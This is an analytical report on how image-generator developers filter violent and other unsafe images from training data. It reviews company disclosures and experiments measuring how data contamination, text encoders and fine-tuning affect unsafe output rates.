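However, reweighting may increase the influence of violent images that the filter missed. These images probably resemble the ones it removed, so the weighting classifier may give them high weights. Two hundred missed images with a weight of 4 would influence the model as much as 800 with a weight of 1. OpenAI did not report whether the reweighted model produced more graphic content than the filtered model had, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice.

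### Why OpenAI loosened its filters for DALL·E 3

A year later, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories it considered especially important, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). (OpenAI wrote that it had "lowered the threshold", which would normally make a filter stricter, but it also wrote that the change enlarged the training set.) OpenAI said it wanted more training data and wanted to reduce the bias against images of women that the sexual filter had caused.

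The second reason does not directly apply to violence. OpenAI's examples of narrower filters were for graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, and neither would catch an ordinary photograph of a fatal accident. OpenAI said it tried to remove the most explicit violent content, so DALL·E 3 was probably trained on little extreme gore. But the looser filter may have let in milder violence, such as a fist fight or a battle painting. OpenAI also relied less on the data filter because it added refusals and classifiers around the model.

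OpenAI had used a broad violence filter and later relaxed it, which is some evidence that such a filter has real drawbacks, though the company may only have wanted to recover the harmless images it had removed.

By August 2024, OpenAI was describing data filtering as a secondary measure. Its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) said that most of the effective testing and mitigation happens after pretraining, because filtering cannot deal with harms that depend on context. OpenAI still used its general safety classifiers to filter its data for violence. For its image-generation datasets, however, it described a filter for "explicit content" and gave only graphic sexual material and child sexual abuse material as examples. It did not say whether the general violence filter covered those datasets. This omission became important in March 2025, when OpenAI released image generation built into GPT-4o.

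OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (December 2024) reported that all the datasets for Sora, the company's first video generator, were filtered to remove the most explicit, violent or otherwise sensitive content, using an extension of the methods from DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. OpenAI also learned from more than 300 early users that artists would need more flexibility around some sensitive subjects than a general tool like ChatGPT allows. A company can relax a prompt classifier for film-makers and keep it strict for everyone else, but a training-data filter affects all users of a model in the same way. This gives a developer with varied customers a practical reason to prefer guardrails to filtering.

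### What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Later statements vary widely. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) has the plainest one from a large American company, listing the "removal of unsafe, violent, or low-quality images" as a step in processing the training data. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025), published three days later, reports filtering the training videos for "compliance and safety metrics" and by "risk areas", which it does not name. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), for a newer video model, uses similar wording. It lists better captions as the only safety measure before training ended, although it mentions safety filtering elsewhere.

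Some model cards refer readers to another model's card for information about training data. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, the general model on which the image generator is based. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* reports that harmful content, including pornographic and violent content, was filtered out "on a case-by-case basis", but doesn't explain how Google decides. Gemini 3 Pro also has to understand images, so Google might have reasons to keep some violent images that it would remove from the data for a stand-alone generator. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* card similarly refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash. For Veo 3.1 Lite, a video model from April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) relies on the Veo 3 card from almost a year earlier.

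OpenAI's statements have become less specific about violence. Its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes rigorous filtering and classifiers against harmful or sensitive content, but the only example it gives is sexual content involving a minor. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 has no section on training data. OpenAI included one again for ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026, with almost the same wording and the same single example as for Sora 2.

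The Qwen and SeFi-Image teams, discussed earlier, were more explicit about violence.

| Model | Developer | What the developer reported filtering from the training data | Is violence named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image (2025) | Qwen team, Alibaba | Sexual, violent or otherwise offensive images | Yes |
| Imagen 4 (2025) | Google | Unsafe, violent or low-quality images | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | Google | Harmful content, including pornographic and violent content, case by case | Yes, with a qualification |
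| SeFi-Image (2026) | SeFi-Image team | Severe violence or gore | Yes, but only for the fine-tuning set |
| GPT-4o image generation (2025) | OpenAI | Violence in general data; sexual material in image-generation data | Not in the filter for image-generation data |
| Sora 2 (2025) | OpenAI | Harmful or sensitive content, with sexual content involving a minor as the example | No, only illegal sexual content |
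| ChatGPT Images 2.5 (2026) | OpenAI | The same | No, only illegal sexual content |
| Veo 3 (2025) | Google | Unsafe captions, and videos by unspecified safety measures | No category named |
| Gemini Omni Flash (2026) | Google DeepMind | Videos by unspecified safety measures | No category named |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0 (2026) | OpenAI | No statement | No |

### When a developer does not mention violence

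The table does not establish that OpenAI trains its current models on gore. The company's recent wording covers "harmful or sensitive content" and mentions sexual content involving a minor only as an example. Its public statements are consistent with still using the filters it described for Sora in 2024, or with having relaxed them again, as it did for DALL·E 3.

Even a statement that mentions violence can be ambiguous. Google did not define "violent" for Imagen 4, so the filter might remove every picture of a boxing match or only pictures of mutilation. None of the developers in the table published the recall of its violence filter or the share of images that the filter removed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any of these models was trained on no graphic violence or just on less than it would have been without the filter. None of the developers mentioned images of humiliation. OpenAI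 came closest when it reported filtering hateful content in its earlier cards, but that would not cover all degradation imagery.

Filtering training images by content may not be the norm. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) describes filtering by quality, such as removing small or badly captioned images, as very common, and filtering by content as less common. Its most prominent examples of content filtering come from LAION-5B, whose makers removed known abuse images and scored the rest for sexual or otherwise unsafe content.

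Developers have a reason to be most explicit about filtering sexual images of children, because possessing them is a crime in many countries. They can also find known examples by hashing, which turns each file into a short code that a computer compares with the codes of catalogued abuse images. Most images of graphic violence are legal to own, so a developer has to decide how to separate news photographs from atrocity videos, and it may prefer not to publish a rule that critics could call too strict or too lax.

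### What European disclosure rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, including two image generators, shows that the form has a section on removing illegal content. Most pictures of gore fall outside that section because images such as a film still of a murder are normally legal. A provider could therefore complete it without mentioning violence.

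In its summary, Google says only that its filtering "may" involve removing pornographic or violent content, or content that violates laws on child sexual abuse material. This is weaker than the Gemini 3 Pro card, where Google says that the process does involve such filtering, case by case. Google gives no amounts in the summary and does not say how the filtering differed between text, images and video, so the summary adds little to the card.

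Providers also use the form to report whether they have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and how they respect website owners who do not want their material used for training, but both questions concern copyright. This copyright focus gives some protection to a news agency that owns a photograph of a massacre, but none to the people in the photograph, who seldom own the copyright.

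OpenAI began letting users opt images out of training when it released DALL·E 3, and it used digital fingerprints to remove those images from GPT-4o's training data. A relative of someone killed on camera might benefit from such a scheme, but only after finding the picture and submitting it. The scheme would also have to recognise other versions of the same footage.

### What the published figures measure

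Company reports contain many safety figures, but hardly any isolate the effect of training data. Google reported that Imagen 4 did as well as or better than Imagen 3 on its development safety tests, which covered violence. The two models may differ in architecture, size and later training as well as in data, so the comparison doesn't show what effect removing violent images had.

Readers could easily mistake a low rate of forbidden images for evidence of a good training-data filter. OpenAI tested ChatGPT Images 2.0 with prompts designed to produce many kinds of forbidden images. In the ordinary mode, 22.0% of the generated images broke OpenAI's rules before any classifier blocked them, compared with 6.7% in the "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request first. OpenAI attributed the difference to training that taught the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones.

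To test Sora 2's safeguards, OpenAI generated videos from adversarial prompts using a "helpful-only" version of the model, which normally means one without training to refuse harmful requests. It then measured how many of the unsafe videos its checks would block in several categories, including violence and gore. OpenAI also warned that without safeguards Sora 2 might produce violence, self-harm and terrorist material. The test required some violent videos, so the model could still depict violence despite whatever OpenAI had removed from the training data. The filtering might have made such videos rarer or less realistic, but OpenAI published nothing that would show how much.

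A company could find out by repeating the GLIDE experiment with a current model and publishing the unsafe-output rates for violence separately. This would be expensive at full scale, because the company would have to train a second generator that it did not plan to release. Hao and colleagues mention cost as a reason to concentrate on input and output filters, which a developer can change without retraining anything. But OpenAI tested its DALL·E 2 filter on an earlier model, and a company today could run the comparison on two small generators, provided the result carries over to larger ones.

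## Training one image model on different shares of unsafe images

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one but gave no figures. Friedrich and colleagues later ran a larger version of that test and published the numbers. They trained the same image generator on seven datasets that differed in size and share of unsafe images, gave each model the same 10,000 prompts, and counted the unsafe pictures it produced. Removing the unsafe training images cut the number of unsafe pictures by about a fifth, but cut violent pictures by much less.

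### Seven datasets and one model

The generator, PRX, has 1.2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Its text encoder is a frozen language model called T5-Gemma. The training images came from three public collections of AI-generated pictures. FLUX, a family of models from Black Forest Labs, produced most of them, and Midjourney produced the rest.

LlavaGuard flagged about 96,000 of the 7.94 million images as unsafe. The researchers removed all of these to make the cleanest dataset. They made the two most contaminated large datasets by adding copies of the flagged images until these made up 5% of one and 9.6% of the other. They also drew smaller datasets at random.

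| Training images | Flagged images, including copies | Contamination rate | Unsafe-output rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |

Every model trained with the same settings for 100,000 steps on batches of 256 images, or 25.6 million images in total, counting repeats. Each image therefore appeared about three times in training if the dataset held 8 million images and 256 times if it held 100,000.

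The 10,000 test prompts included 1,000 harmless ones and 9,000 adversarial ones, which were meant to elicit unsafe images, with 1,000 for each of LlavaGuard's nine categories. Many came from websites where people share prompts, so they partly reflect what users ask for. LlavaGuard was the main classifier used to assess the resulting images. Llama Guard 3 Vision, ShieldGemma 2 and the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion were also run on the same images.

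### How unsafe output rose with the share of unsafe images

Among the four large datasets, the unsafe-output rate rose with the share of flagged images, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Raising the share from zero to 1.2% added 4 percentage points to the rate, while raising it from 5% to 9.6%, which doubled the number of flagged images, added less than one.

Friedrich and colleagues summarize the results with a curve that rises and then levels off:

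q(p) = q₀ + Δ · pⁿ / (kⁿ + pⁿ).

Here p is the contamination rate and q(p) is the predicted unsafe-output rate. The best fit has q₀ = 16.6%, the rate with no flagged images, and Δ = 10.6 points, the most that contamination can add. The curve reaches half of that increase at k = 1.2%, and n = 1.16 sets how steeply it rises. It levels off at about 27%, however high the contamination. But the formula has four adjustable numbers, and the seven datasets have only four different contamination rates, so some version of it was almost bound to fit well. That makes it a poor basis for predicting other results, though it is a convenient description of these.

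The curve rises steeply at first, so a filter that misses some unsafe images can lose much of its benefit. In a later test on 4,000 of the prompts, the unsafe-output rate was 20.0% for a model trained with all of the flagged images, 18.4% with half of them (a contamination rate of 0.6%) and 15.6% with none. Removing half of the flagged images therefore achieved 1.6 points of the possible 4.4-point reduction. Each rate could be off by about a point, so the true share may well be closer to half, but there is no sign that catching the first few unsafe images brings most of the benefit.

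Chance also affects training, because a model's parameters start from random values. The researchers therefore trained five filtered models (0% unsafe images) and five unfiltered ones (1.2%), and generated five sets of 10,000 images from each. The average unsafe-output rate was 17.7% for the filtered models and 21.8% for the unfiltered ones. Rates for the filtered models ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, all below the lowest rate for the unfiltered models, 20.6%.

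Among the 25 results for each dataset, the figures for the first model with five different generation seeds (the numbers that fix the starting noise) are identical to the figures for five different models with the first generation seed. This looks like a copying mistake and makes the exact spread doubtful. The main difference does not depend on these figures, because a separate pair of training runs also gave about 4 points.

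### The share of unsafe images or their number

If two datasets have the same share of violent images, one with a billion images contains a thousand times as many violent ones as one with a million. If the number of violent images matters rather than their share, the larger dataset needs a stricter filter.

Friedrich and colleagues could separate the effect of the share of unsafe images from the effect of their number, because some of their datasets had the same share and others had the same number. When the share was 1.2%, the model trained on 8 million images had an unsafe-output rate of 20.6% and the one trained on a million had a rate of 21.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the number was 96,000, the rate was 20.6% with the unsafe images mixed into 8 million and 26.2% with them mixed into a million. The share therefore seems to matter more than the number.

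This makes sense because the model trains on one batch of images at a time. At a contamination rate of 1.2%, a batch of 256 images contains about three unsafe ones, and at 9.6% it contains about 25. Dataset size doesn't change these numbers, so the unsafe images affect each parameter update about equally in a large dataset and a small one.

However, a model trained on a million images was also trained on each unsafe image about 26 times, compared with three times for a model trained on 8 million, so repetition could have caused the higher rate of unsafe outputs. To check this, the researchers trained the 0.6% model for twice as long, which doubled the repetition of each unsafe image. Its unsafe-output rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, whereas doubling the share of unsafe images to 1.2% had added 1.6 percentage points. This is fairly good evidence that the share, rather than repetition,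 caused the higher rate, although it comes from one training run with a low share of unsafe images.

The pattern did not hold for the smallest dataset, which had only 100,000 images. At the same 1.2% contamination, the unsafe-output rate was 23.5%, and the pictures were much less varied. The pattern may not hold for much larger datasets either, since the largest one tested had under 9 million images and the Qwen team trained on billions. If it does hold at that scale, collecting more data won't change the unsafe-output rate as long as the share of unsafe images stays the same.

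### Harmless prompts

The 1,000 harmless prompts test OpenAI's worry that a model trained on unfiltered data might produce graphic images nobody asked for. On these prompts, the model trained without flagged images produced 12 unsafe pictures, while the models trained on data with 1.2%, 5% and 9.6% flagged images produced 9, 10 and 5. Unsafe output increased only for adversarial prompts, where the rate rose from 18.3% to 22.8%, 28.2% and 29.2%.

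Friedrich and colleagues regard the 1% on harmless prompts as classifier noise, which is plausible because the most contaminated model had the fewest.

The captions are another reason for caution, besides the small number of harmless prompts. AI models had written or expanded most of them, so they tended to describe what was in the picture. A generator trained on such captions can learn to draw a wound only when the prompt mentions one. Many captions on the open web are less descriptive. If the caption for a photograph of dead soldiers gives only the town and the date, a model may learn to associate the town with corpses. OpenAI trained DALL·E 2 on captioned images from the internet, so its worry was more reasonable for that model than these results suggest. The worry applies less to developers that rewrite their captions, as many now do.

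In the first version of the paper, Friedrich and colleagues overstate the effect of the flagged images when they call the step from 1.2% unsafe training images to 20.6% unsafe output a "17-fold amplification." The model trained on no flagged images already produced 16.6% unsafe output, so only the remaining 4 points, about 3.3 times 1.2, can come from the flagged images. Even this smaller multiple depends on the test, in which nine prompts in ten asked for something unsafe. With harmless prompts, the model trained on 1.2% unsafe images produced 0.9% unsafe output, slightly less than the share in its training data.

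### Why violence fell less than nudity

To show what happened to violent output in particular, the table gives the share of all 10,000 generated images that LlavaGuard placed in each category, for three of the large datasets. The last column compares the filtered dataset with the original one.

| Category | 9.6% contamination | 1.2% (original) | 0% (filtered) | Relative change from filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
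| Violence, harm or cruelty | 7.11% | 5.47% | 4.98% | −9% |
| Nudity | 5.07% | 4.54% | 2.71% | −40% |
| Weapons or substance abuse | 3.68% | 3.72% | 2.92% | −22% |
| Sexual content | 3.88% | 3.20% | 2.39% | −25% |
| Disasters or emergencies | 2.29% | 1.31% | 1.40% | +7% |
| Animal cruelty | 1.99% | 1.35% | 1.00% | −26% |
| Hate, humiliation, harassment | 1.21% | 0.45% | 0.57% | +27% |
| Criminal planning | 0.53% | 0.40% | 0.36% | −10% |
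| Self-harm | 0.60% | 0.18% | 0.23% | +28% |

Filtering reduced the number of images containing nudity by 40%, from 454 to 271, and the number containing violence by only 9%, from 547 to 498. The drop in nudity is far larger than chance would explain, but a drop in violence of that size would appear about one time in eight even if filtering had no effect on violence. So the experiment does not establish that removing the flagged images made this model less likely to produce violent pictures.

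At a much higher contamination rate of 9.6%, violent output rose to 7.11%, an increase over the filtered model that is too large to be chance. The smaller datasets do not show the same pattern. According to figures in the first version of the paper by Friedrich and colleagues, models trained on a million images had violence rates of 6.82% at 1.2% contamination and 6.81% at 9.6%, while nudity rose from 3.70% to 5.73%. The highest violence rate, 8.64%, came from the model trained on 100,000 images. LlavaGuard had flagged at most about 170 of those images for violence, so a large supply of violent examples probably did not cause the high rate.

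One likely reason for the difference is that harmless pictures show what a model needs to draw a fight, such as two people, a raised fist and an angry face, but pictures of dressed people do not show the body under the clothes. The violence rule that Helff and colleagues wrote for LlavaGuard covers people "planning or engaging in violence" and does not mention blood or injury. A model could therefore produce many images that count as violent without being able to depict a wound.

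If that is right, gore may behave more like nudity than like the rest of the violence category, because the inside of a body is as hard to guess from the outside as a naked body is from a dressed one. Friedrich and colleagues also expect wounds to depend strongly on the training images, but they measured violence as a whole. The 9% is consistent with a large fall in gore and no change in fist fights, but also with no change in either. They seem to have become less confident about this, since the first version of their paper named violence among the categories that respond strongly and the later one names only nudity and sexual content.

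The filter also removed fewer violent images than nude ones, since LlavaGuard had flagged about 13,700 images for violence and 26,800 for nudity. That explains only part of the difference in results, because for every 1,000 flagged images removed in each category, violent output fell by 3.6 images per 10,000 and nudity by 6.8. For weapons and substance abuse, the largest flagged category, the drop was only 2.2 per 10,000, so a developer cannot predict a filter's benefit from the number of images it removes.

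Finally, the filtered dataset may have kept many images related to violence. In the labelled dataset that Helff and colleagues built for LlavaGuard, a picture of a soldier with a rifle counts as safe because nothing in it promotes violence. If LlavaGuard learned to follow this rule, many pictures of armed soldiers may have stayed in the filtered data, and they would make it easier for a generator to draw a battle.

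### Hate and humiliation

Removing the flagged images did not reduce output in the hate and humiliation category, which went from 45 images to 57, a change well within chance. Output in this category was higher in the two most contaminated models, but the researchers had added equal numbers of copies from each category, so rare categories grew much more in proportion than common ones. By my arithmetic, this multiplied the hate images in the training data almost thirtyfold, the violent ones about sevenfold and the weapons images about threefold. That may be why hate output more than doubled while weapons output stayed flat.

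These figures are weak evidence about degradation imagery in general, since much of it may fall outside LlavaGuard's category. For material within the category, removing about 3,000 training images made no visible difference.

### What remained after filtering

The residual floor is the rate of unsafe outputs that remains after a developer removes every flagged image from the training data. Here it was 16.6%, about four-fifths of the unfiltered model's rate. Violence was the largest category, making up 30% of the unsafe outputs.

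A simple explanation for the floor is that LlavaGuard missed some unsafe images and the model learned from them. Friedrich and colleagues tested this by keeping only images that all four classifiers rated safe. This removed more than a million further images, mostly because of Llama Guard 3 Vision, and the floor fell to 13.6%. Missed images may therefore explain some of the floor, but hardly most of it. The size of the improvement is uncertain because it comes from one training run, and results for models trained on images filtered by LlavaGuard alone varied by more than 3 points between runs. In a second comparison, with 769,000 images in each dataset, the stricter filter gave 13.8% and the ordinary one 15.3%.

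The researchers also tested whether the floor came from using AI-generated training images, by training a model on 1.49 million real photographs from MONET that LlavaGuard had rated safe. Its unsafe-output rate was 23.1%, higher than that of the model trained on unfiltered synthetic images, so the floor is not limited to synthetic data. But they trained no model on the unfiltered photographs, so nobody knows how much filtering them helped. This is a serious gap, since most developers deciding whether to train on gore are filtering real photographs.

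Changing the text encoder had a larger effect than either filter. SafeCLIP is a version of the CLIP encoder trained further to remove unsafe concepts.

| Text encoder | Original data (1.2%) | Filtered data (0%) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 20.6% | 16.6% |
| CLIP | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| SafeCLIP | 13.0% | 9.6% |

With SafeCLIP, the floor fell from 16.6% to 9.6%. About 2 of those 7 points came from switching to CLIP, and the other 5 came from SafeCLIP's safety training. Even when trained on unfiltered data, the model with SafeCLIP produced fewer unsafe images than the model with T5-Gemma trained on filtered data. Filtering still helped by 3.4 to 4 points with every encoder, so a developer can benefit from combining it with a safer encoder. Tripling the original model's size to 3.6 billion parameters barely changed the floor, from 16.6% to 16.3%.

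In the first version of their paper, Friedrich and colleagues attributed the floor to the text encoder, which had learned about unsafe subjects from its own training data. To find this knowledge, they later took the average difference between T5-Gemma's numbers for 400 unsafe prompts and for 400 safe ones, and removed that component whenever the model generated an image. This did not lower the unsafe-output rate, which was 16.8%, compared with 15.6% without the change. They now think the generator itself is responsible, because it can combine harmless things it has learned into unsafe pictures.

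The test rules out only a simple version of the encoder explanation, since the encoder could represent unsafe subjects in a way that no single component captures. But the SafeCLIP result also fits the newer view. A generator that can draw a stabbing still needs information from the encoder that the prompt describes one, and SafeCLIP may pass on less of that information.

Some of the floor may also come from errors by LlavaGuard. A quarter of the way through training, it flagged about 30% of the images from the model that had seen no flagged images, almost the same share as from the unfiltered model. By the end of training, the rate for the filtered model had halved. LlavaGuard was probably misclassifying half-formed bodies in the early images as injured or naked, since the model is unlikely to have been better at depicting violence and nudity early on. A small generator still draws some distorted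 bodies after training, and LlavaGuard may mistake some of those for violence too.

### Picture quality

Removing the flagged images did not measurably reduce the quality of the generated images. The researchers generated 30,000 images from captions of everyday photographs and compared them with real photographs using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of two sets of images differ, so lower is better. The FID was 28.1 for the filtered model, 27.9 for the unfiltered one and 27.7 for the most contaminated one. Scores for how well the images matched their captions were also nearly identical.

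This is good evidence that filtering about 1% of a dataset does not make ordinary pictures worse, but it doesn't test the more specific worry about anatomy. Everyday photographs contain few injuries or exposed muscles, and a model that was slightly worse at drawing how a limp body falls would have almost the same average score over 30,000 pictures of kitchens, dogs and buses. The scores also don't show what would happen if a developer removed whole subjects instead of a small share of images.

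### Fine-tuning on safe images

Developers usually fine-tune a model before releasing it, so Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models on Alchemist, a set of about 3,100 high-quality images that all four classifiers had rated safe.

| Contamination rate in pretraining (about 8 million images) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% | 8.7 |
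| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% | 6.0 |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% | 4.4 |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% | 5.8 |

All four models became less safe, and the cleanest one worsened the most. The filtered model's advantage over the unfiltered one shrank from 4 points to 1.3. For a developer with an ordinary dataset, most of the measured benefit of filtering was therefore gone by the time the model was ready for release.

The fine-tuning images cannot have taught the model much about violence directly. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the model more capable and its pictures more realistic, so it carried out unsafe requests more convincingly. They suspect that something similar has happened across successive generations of released models. If fine-tuning had this effect, the filtered model could already depict unsafe subjects but drew them badly, as it did other things.

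Damage from overtraining could also explain the increase. The fine-tuning went through the same few thousand images about 1,600 times, and when the researchers repeated it with SafeCLIP on different hardware, the pictures degraded into artefacts that the judge flagged. They then tried a much shorter run of 1,000 steps. The filtered model's rate of unsafe images again rose by 8.7 points with T5-Gemma, and it rose by 9.4 points with SafeCLIP, from 9.2% to 18.6%. Overtraining therefore probably doesn't explain the whole increase. The SafeCLIP model was still almost 6 points safer than the other after fine-tuning, so the encoder's benefit lasted better than the filter's.

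### How far the results can be trusted

The four judges gave very different estimates of how many images were unsafe. For the filtered model, the rates ranged from 9.2% (Llama Guard 3 Vision and the Stable Diffusion checker) to 19.3% (ShieldGemma 2). Their estimates of how much filtering reduced unsafe output were much closer, ranging from 16% to 23%. The reduction is more reliable than the rate of unsafe images that remains after filtering, because a judge that is too strict or too lenient makes similar mistakes on both models, and these largely cancel out in a comparison.

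The agreement among the judges is less reassuring because not all of them are reliable. Llama Guard 3 Vision's strictness apparently varies widely between settings. It missed nearly every unsafe image in the tests by Helff and colleagues, but here it flagged more than five times as many training images as any other judge.

LlavaGuard has a different problem because it both filtered the training data and served as the main judge of the output. Any kind of violence it fails to recognise would stay in the filtered dataset and also go uncounted in the output. Human reviewers agreed with 88% of its safety ratings, but its makers trained it on images from a psychology database and web searches, and recommended adding AI-generated images in future. Four of the five people who wrote *No Safe Dose* had also worked on LlavaGuard.

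The use of synthetic training images matters more for gore than for most subjects, because commercial image generators often refuse or tone down graphic requests. The 13,700 images flagged for violence may therefore include many dramatic battle scenes and few realistic injuries. If so, removing them would barely change what the model learns about gore. Removing violent images from a web-scale collection that includes photographs of real killings could have a larger effect.

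Felix Friedrich, the lead author, works for Black Forest Labs, which also provided computing resources. The company sells image generators and has an interest in how much blame falls on training data. Its preferred result is not obvious, since the paper recommends filtering as cheap and effective but also finds that filtering leaves most of the problem in place. The researchers share their models, generated images and safety labels with other researchers on request. Those researchers could therefore have people mark which violent images show blood or injury, and find out whether the small fall in violence hides a larger fall in gore.

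## What a model loses when whole categories of images are removed

Friedrich and colleagues removed about 1% of a dataset and measured no loss of picture quality. Removing whole subjects might well lower quality if training on one kind of picture improves a model's pictures of other kinds, as the main argument for keeping violent images assumes. Researchers have tested this assumption by adding or removing whole kinds of image, but mostly harmless ones such as sketches, dogs and jeans.

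### Experiments with CLIP up to 2024

Most of the early tests used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. CLIP can classify a picture by choosing the best match from a list of names. It classified drawings and paintings far better than earlier classifiers, which had learned mostly from photographs.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) attributes CLIP's robustness to the choice of training images, after ruling out dataset size, captions and the training objective as the main cause. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) compared datasets of 450,000 images each, and more varied pictures of each subject seemed to help CLIP cope with the imbalance between common and rare subjects. But *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that the better training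 source depended on the visual factor, such as shape or pattern.

These results leave open whether variety helps with a kind of image that the training data lacks. Web collections contain many drawings, so CLIP may have learned about drawings from drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested this. The researchers labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from drawings and paintings, and extracted 57 million photographs. They then compared a CLIP model trained only on these photographs with models trained on equally many images of mixed kinds.

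| Training set (57 million images each) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on drawings and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million drawings and paintings | 39.0% | 40.8% |

Without drawings in its training data, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on drawings. Its accuracy on photographs was slightly higher than when it was trained on randomly chosen images, presumably because it had more photographs to learn from. The relative loss on drawings was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million.

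When the researchers added drawings to a fixed set of photographs, the model's accuracy on photographs rose slightly and soon levelled off. If gore behaves like drawings, removing it would mainly make the model worse at gore, which is what the developer wants. Transfer in the other direction was stronger, since a model that had learned from many photographs needed far fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy on drawings. A model that knows ordinary bodies well may likewise be able to learn gore from the few violent images that an imperfect filter misses.

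### What experiments since 2025 add

Later work has looked more closely at when transfer happens. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP on different mixtures of photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, doodles and sketches, using datasets of comparable size. They then tested each model on sketches of the same objects.

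When trained almost entirely on photographs, CLIP classified 19.5% of the sketches correctly. Adding all the other styles except sketches raised this to 30.1%, and a model that had also seen sketches of the tested objects reached 44.3%. The other styles thus provided a little over two-fifths of the total improvement. Similarly, a generator trained without gore might learn some of the same things from surgical photographs, anatomical drawings and film make-up. The filter would then be less effective, but it would also remove less of the model's useful knowledge.

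Adding styles to the training data did not always help. Some slightly lowered accuracy on the test style, and CLIP remained poor at doodles with every mixture that left them out. Kempf and colleagues found that training on one style helped with another when the model used the same internal features for both, which it apparently did not do for doodles. So the value of violent images for other tasks should depend on what they have in common with those tasks. Gore could plausibly help a model draw muscles or surgery, but it probably would not help with kitchens or buses.

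A partial sample of a style could be worse than none. When the training data included sketches of some objects but not of the tested ones, accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. The researchers suspected that CLIP had learned to label any sketch as one of the objects sketched in its training data. In support of this, accuracy rose to 36.9% when the training sketches showed objects that were not among the possible answers. A violence filter may leave a similarly lopsided sample. If the only blood left in a dataset is in Halloween pictures, a generator might learn to add a costume whenever a prompt mentions blood.

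Careful selection of training data can also improve a model's performance on unfamiliar images. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) reports strong results from changing the data alone, with the architecture and computing budget fixed. But the selection process combined filtering with removing duplicates, rebalancing subjects and adding synthetic examples, so the gain is not evidence that filtering alone helps. It does suggest that developers can offset some of the losses from filtering by adding other data.

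### How a model can keep the lighting and lose the gun

CLIP only recognises images, and a generator might lose different things. Rajan and colleagues therefore trained image generators with and without whole categories of images. They also trained their own design, in which a removable part of the network learns the unwanted subjects.

In a toy example, the researchers train a model on handwritten digits, where only the unwanted digits, 5 to 9, appear in thick strokes. They split each caption in two, so for a thick 9, one part of the network receives "a digit 9" and another receives "a thick digit". After training, they discard the part that learned the shapes of 5 to 9. The remaining model can draw a thick 3, though its training data had no thick 3s, but it can't draw a 9.

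The full design has three branches, each with its own parameters for attention, the operation through which the words of a prompt influence the picture. The shared branch is always active. A safe image also activates the safe branch, and an unsafe image activates the unsafe branch. If x stands for the numbers that represent the picture at some point in the network, an attention layer changes them as follows:

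x ← x + Δ_shared + Δ_mode.

The network computes Δ_shared from a caption that leaves out the main subject. It computes Δ_mode from a caption that names the subject, using either the safe or the unsafe branch. For a photograph of a rifle lying on sand, the unsafe branch receives a caption naming the rifle, while the shared branch receives one about a dark object on sand. The shared branch can then learn about sand, shadows and dark metal, but is less likely to learn what a rifle looks like.

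This encourages separation but does not guarantee it. The shared branch and the parts of the network outside the branches still train on the picture of the rifle, even though the caption does not mention a rifle. The separation worked well in tests on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. With the unsafe branch removed, a classifier recognised the requested unsafe object in almost none of the generated pictures. When prompts described the object without naming it, the classifier recognised it in 6.2% of pictures, compared with 40.2% for an ordinary model trained on everything.

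### Removing 38% of a web dataset

For a more realistic test, Rajan and colleagues used CC12M, a collection of 12 million captioned web images, and chose 11 categories to restrict. They considered six of them unsafe: firearms, bladed weapons, children, copyrighted characters, famous artworks and famous landmarks. The other five (dogs, dinosaurs, mythical creatures, jackets and jeans) were harmless and were included to see whether the method works for any concept. None of the categories was gore, torture or humiliation.

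An AI model labelled roughly 38% of the images as containing at least one of the 11 categories. The researchers trained a safe-only model without those images, a full model on all the images, and a branched model on all the images, then removed the branched model's unsafe branch. Because web images often show many things at once, this version of the branched model had only a shared branch and an unsafe branch. The researchers used safe images with their whole captions to train the shared branch.

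| Model | Restricted output | DPG-Bench | PRISM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-only | 5.87% | 79.30 | 4.79 |
| Full | 56.42% | 84.21 | 5.59 |
| Branched | 13.29% | 82.31 | 5.02 |

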